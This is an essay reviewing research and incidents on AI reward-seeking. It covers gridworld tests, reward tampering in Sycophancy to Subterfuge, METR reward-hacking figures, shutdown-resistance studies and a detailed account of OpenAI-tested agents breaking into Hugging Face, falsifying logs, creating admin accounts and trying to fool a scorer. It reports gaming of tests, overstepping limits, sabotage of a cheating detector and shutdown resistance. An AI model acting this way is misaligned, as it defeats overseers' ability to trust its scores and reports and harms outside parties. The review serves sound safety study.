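A model that earns its grader's approval could have any of several goals, which give it very different reasons to seek lasting control. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that pursue reward for the current training episode from models that pursue the return from a single action. Researchers also distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which approval is the final goal, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which the model seeks approval now to achieve something else later.

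| What the model finally wants | Reason to gain lasting control of its feedback |
| --- | --- |
| Credit for its present action | None |
| Reward in this episode | Only if control pays off before the episode ends |
| Reward for as long as possible | Strong, as in the formal models |
| Something else, which retraining might change | Strong, but to stop the feedback from changing it |

Højmark and colleagues' test can't tell these models apart, because all of them would follow the grader while it was monitoring them. The test's documents describe conflicts between the grader and other parties. A test of how far ahead a model pursues reward would have to make reward now conflict with reward later. For instance, researchers could teach one copy of the model that a high score today leads to easier grading next month, and another copy that it leads to harsher grading.

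The indirect evidence is mixed. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking is probably closer to the terminal kind, but a terminal reward-seeker may care about reward in one episode or across all of them. Some people who saw o3's reasoning concluded that it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found that reassuring. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied the model concluded instead that "we can't tell what it is". OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, models' reasoning about graders and tests had become so elaborate that its researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

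An AI model that cares only about the current episode can still become unsafe as episodes get longer. In the earlier model of the robot and its camera, control became worthwhile once the episode was long enough, and companies lengthen episodes when they train AI models on longer tasks.

The clearest sign of a model considering effects beyond the current episode comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). In ordinary tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but this is their best guess from reading transcripts.

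In these cases, GLM-5.3 behaved well to preserve goals that it seemed to think its developers shared, not to raise its future rewards. This is much closer to Pope's agent guarding the button than to the rat pressing its lever, and none of the examples involved taking over a reward channel. A model with goals its developers didn't share could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

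## What AI systems have done to their scoring and feedback

GLM-5.3 only reasoned about its training, but other AI systems have interfered with how people score them, taking very different amounts of control. If the cleaning robot sweeps only the tiles its camera can see, it exploits a flawed score without tampering with the equipment. If it tapes a photograph over the lens, it alters the scoring process. If it changes the camera's password so that next month's reports will also be good, it secures later feedback. Examples of exploitation are common and examples of alteration are increasing, but there are very few examples of systems trying to secure later feedback.

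### Exploiting a flawed score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small worlds in which an agent received a visible reward while a hidden "performance function" recorded how well it did what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the agent earned 3 points whenever it moved clockwise onto an arrow tile, so it could score as well by going back and forth over one arrow as by going round the track. In another world, the agent lost 30 points for taking a short cut, but only if a supervisor was present. The researchers trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both went back and forth over the arrow and took the short cut when the supervisor was away, but neither interfered with the scoring itself.

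More capable systems have also cheated on realistic tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) reports tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks, probably partly because it could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Most of the cheating exploited weaknesses in the score, but in one case o3 altered the scoring process itself by tampering with the clock that timed its program. When the researchers described such behaviour to o3 and asked ten times whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no each time.

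Cheating was still common in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a later METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The summary also mentions an Anthropic system card, the safety report published with a model, that describes an agent widening a confidence interval to make a cheated result look plausible. The 16% can't be compared with figures from 2025 to establish a trend, because the tasks were different and it counts only successful runs.

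OpenAI found agents cheating in its own training runs. It asked one agent to recreate a software library that the agent could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed models' written reasoning and found that cheating increased during the training runs that led up to the incidents of July 2026. In most cases, the models found answers on public websites or in old versions of files. OpenAI points out that people sometimes want an agent to find a short cut, so it is hard to say where cheating begins.

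### Altering the scoring process

The tomato task that Opryshko and colleagues later reused also comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. Both learning programs used the task's bucket, which makes every tomato look watered, and let the real plants dry. This alters the scoring process by corrupting the observation from which the program calculates reward.

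Leike and colleagues accept that the task may seem unfair, since an agent that learns only from reward can't tell the bucket from a sprinkler that really waters every plant. The false reading was already there and easy for the agent to reach, as it was in the earlier test of Q-learning on a grid with a corrupt tile.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model could progress from mild cheating to tampering with its own reward. They first rewarded a model for agreeing with users' politics, then for flattering users in tasks that involved tools, and then for editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, they gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the file that computed its reward. Although it had not been trained to change that file, the model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials.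 In seven of those, it also edited the tests that would have revealed the change.

A control model that skipped these stages never tampered in 100,000 trials, so the earlier training almost certainly caused the tampering. Retraining the model not to flatter people reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Tampering was very rare, though, and the researchers had designed every stage to reward cheating.

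In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers used more realistic training. They taught a model several ways to make tests pass for code that didn't work, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to use these tricks, which alter the scoring process. At about the same time, tests showed it becoming more deceptive and more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, although the researchers hadn't trained it to do either.

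The effect depended on how the researchers described the cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is a system that breaks rules. If so, the same tampering can affect a model's other behaviour quite differently depending on whether the tampering was allowed.

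### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

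Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* recounts that OpenAI first said the agents were after solutions to the test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, though, and believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face so they could make a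 false success look genuine.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest period. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
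| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier records as the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and evidence of how the scorer treated it.

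The agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

The break-in was therefore a step towards altering the scoring process, but it did not alter it. Other work on the message board went further. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of them. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Agents also tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier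 ones, but neither investigation found that any test had used a replacement.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the labels in the table closely. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important without a note in the text. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that official accident investigators have.

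### Acting to secure later feedback

In another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, unless it takes a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, which secured its later reward within the same episode. Rainbow learned not to press it, as theory predicted for its type of learning rule, but only after the researchers slightly changed how it recorded the interrupted actions. Whether a simple learner disables its interruption can therefore depend on a detail of its code that is unrelated to any desire to survive.

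The clearest example in a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study. The researchers asked the model that had learned to cheat to work on code for their safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating. It sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. A weaker detector would make later cheating harder to catch, so the sabotage could help the model keep getting favorable feedback. This doesn't prove that the model sabotaged the work for that reason, because the same training had made it misbehave in many other ways.

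Some of the agents in OpenAI's tests also gained access that outlasted their tasks. In June 2026, agents created administrator accounts on a shared software service. OpenAI shut the service down in early July, but agents broke into its replacement. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The same day, an agent took over parts of a live ExploitGym evaluation, including connections that other agents were using. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

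By taking over a live test, the agents gained control of the scoring environment, and the accounts made that control easier to regain. But OpenAI doesn't report that the agents were trying to influence their scores in future tests or their rewards in future training. The evidence fits agents that wanted lasting access for their current tasks. The distinction matters because many kinds of agents would find administrator access useful, including ones with no interest in their feedback.

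### Rival explanations

People disagree about why systems do these things, and most of the evidence comes from July. Pressure from impossible tasks explains much of it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. But pressure explains only why agents looked for another way to pass. They could instead have stopped and reported that the task seemed impossible.

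Training probably taught the agents in the July incidents not to stop. OpenAI's review found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the research model's training runs, and that some earned reward by doing so. In one case, a task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the agent's interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and got the reward. Some agents also learned in training to exchange data through improvised channels. A habit learned in training is therefore the best-supported explanation for how the July incidents began, although a habit of trying anything that might raise the score is hard to distinguish from pursuing the score.

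Instruction-following can't explain how the attack started, because the agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness. One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But instruction-following may help explain how the attack spread. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, and many agents treated messages on the board as orders. For example, one agent stopped because it had doubts about running unauthorised code, but carried on when another agent wrote "GO".

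The agents may also have been playing a role. OpenAI had given them a hacker's job, and they called themselves a "swarm" and talked of "sacrifice", much like characters in science fiction. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This shows that the setting had a large effect, but it doesn't show that the agents thought the attack was fictional. Many of them recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, and a few refused to take part because of this.

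Reward-seeking explains why agents kept working for days after they had the correct flag, which the other accounts leave out. The agents believed that the scorer wouldn't accept the flag. An agent that wanted only to find it would have stopped, and one that wanted to complete the task properly would have had no reason to stage a success. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader rewarded.

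Some agents gathered information for others by running experiments that were likely to end their own attempts. This doesn't fit the simplest version of reward-seeking either, in which each agent wants a high score for itself. Many of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That explains why they had little to lose, but not why they wanted to help. They seem either to have cared about passing the test as a group or to have cooperated out of habit in a situation where nobody wanted them to.

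In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent told one. But the agents rarely tried to hide from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks and scorers, which suggests that they were working around immediate obstacles and had no long-term plan to escape human control.

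Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic". The known causes look fairly ordinary: impossible tasks, rewarded cheating and training in teamwork. But together they produced an attack that most people would not have expected from any one of them, so the ordinariness of each cause is not very reassuring. The behaviour is also not limited to OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that agents went outside the permitted scope 19 times in a British government test that began on 25 July, and that 17 of those cases involved another company's models. It doesn't say that any of these agents interfered with scoring.

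### Benchmarks of instrumental behaviour

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tasks meant to measure instrumental behaviour directly. In these tasks, a language model might avoid shutdown, copy itself or deceive people to achieve a goal. Another model judges whether the answer shows such behaviour.

The results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), Hoscilowicz added a short passage to the end of each task. A version of the open model Qwen3 showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of cases when the passage encouraged it and in 2.82% when the passage discouraged it. It is hard to call either number the model's natural tendency. The benchmark seems better at measuring how easily people can steer a model than what the model would do without steering.

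A similar dispute concerns shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even when told to allow it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that the prompt gave conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

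This is strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive, at least in those models and that setting. The original behaviour could still cause harm, since people often give unclear instructions. The evidence also doesn't fully apply to ExploitGym, where the agents broke clear instructions about the intended method. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would take control of its feedback.

### Telling a general drive from a local exploit

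An agent might cheat only because a task is impossible and a trick is available, or it might tend to take control of its feedback regardless of the task. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving the same model many unrelated tasks and changing one condition at a time.

| Change to the test | Prediction for a local exploit | Prediction for a general drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can get full marks honestly | It leaves the scorer alone | It takes control if that could help later |
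| The designers remove the familiar trick | It stops interfering | It looks for another route |
| Control costs marks now and helps only in later tasks | It leaves the scorer alone | It gives up marks to gain control |
| The agent has a quite different goal | Its behaviour changes with the task | It still seeks control |

The strongest evidence that agents seek control over their feedback would come from an agent that accepted a lower score on a task it could easily finish in order to control how people scored its later work. The agent would have to do this across many goals and without any hint in the prompt, and ideally after training that had never rewarded anything similar. Researchers would also need to check that the agent understood how this control would benefit it, because an agent that explores at random will sometimes change a setting by accident.

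The July agents meet one of these conditions. When one approach failed, they tried others, from falsifying records to searching another company's computers. But nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones no model had solved, and they directed their efforts at the test they were taking. On present evidence, they seem more likely to have had a broad habit of getting past obstacles to passing than to have wanted control of feedback in general.

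Finding out more would require experiments on the models themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. They also couldn't run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.
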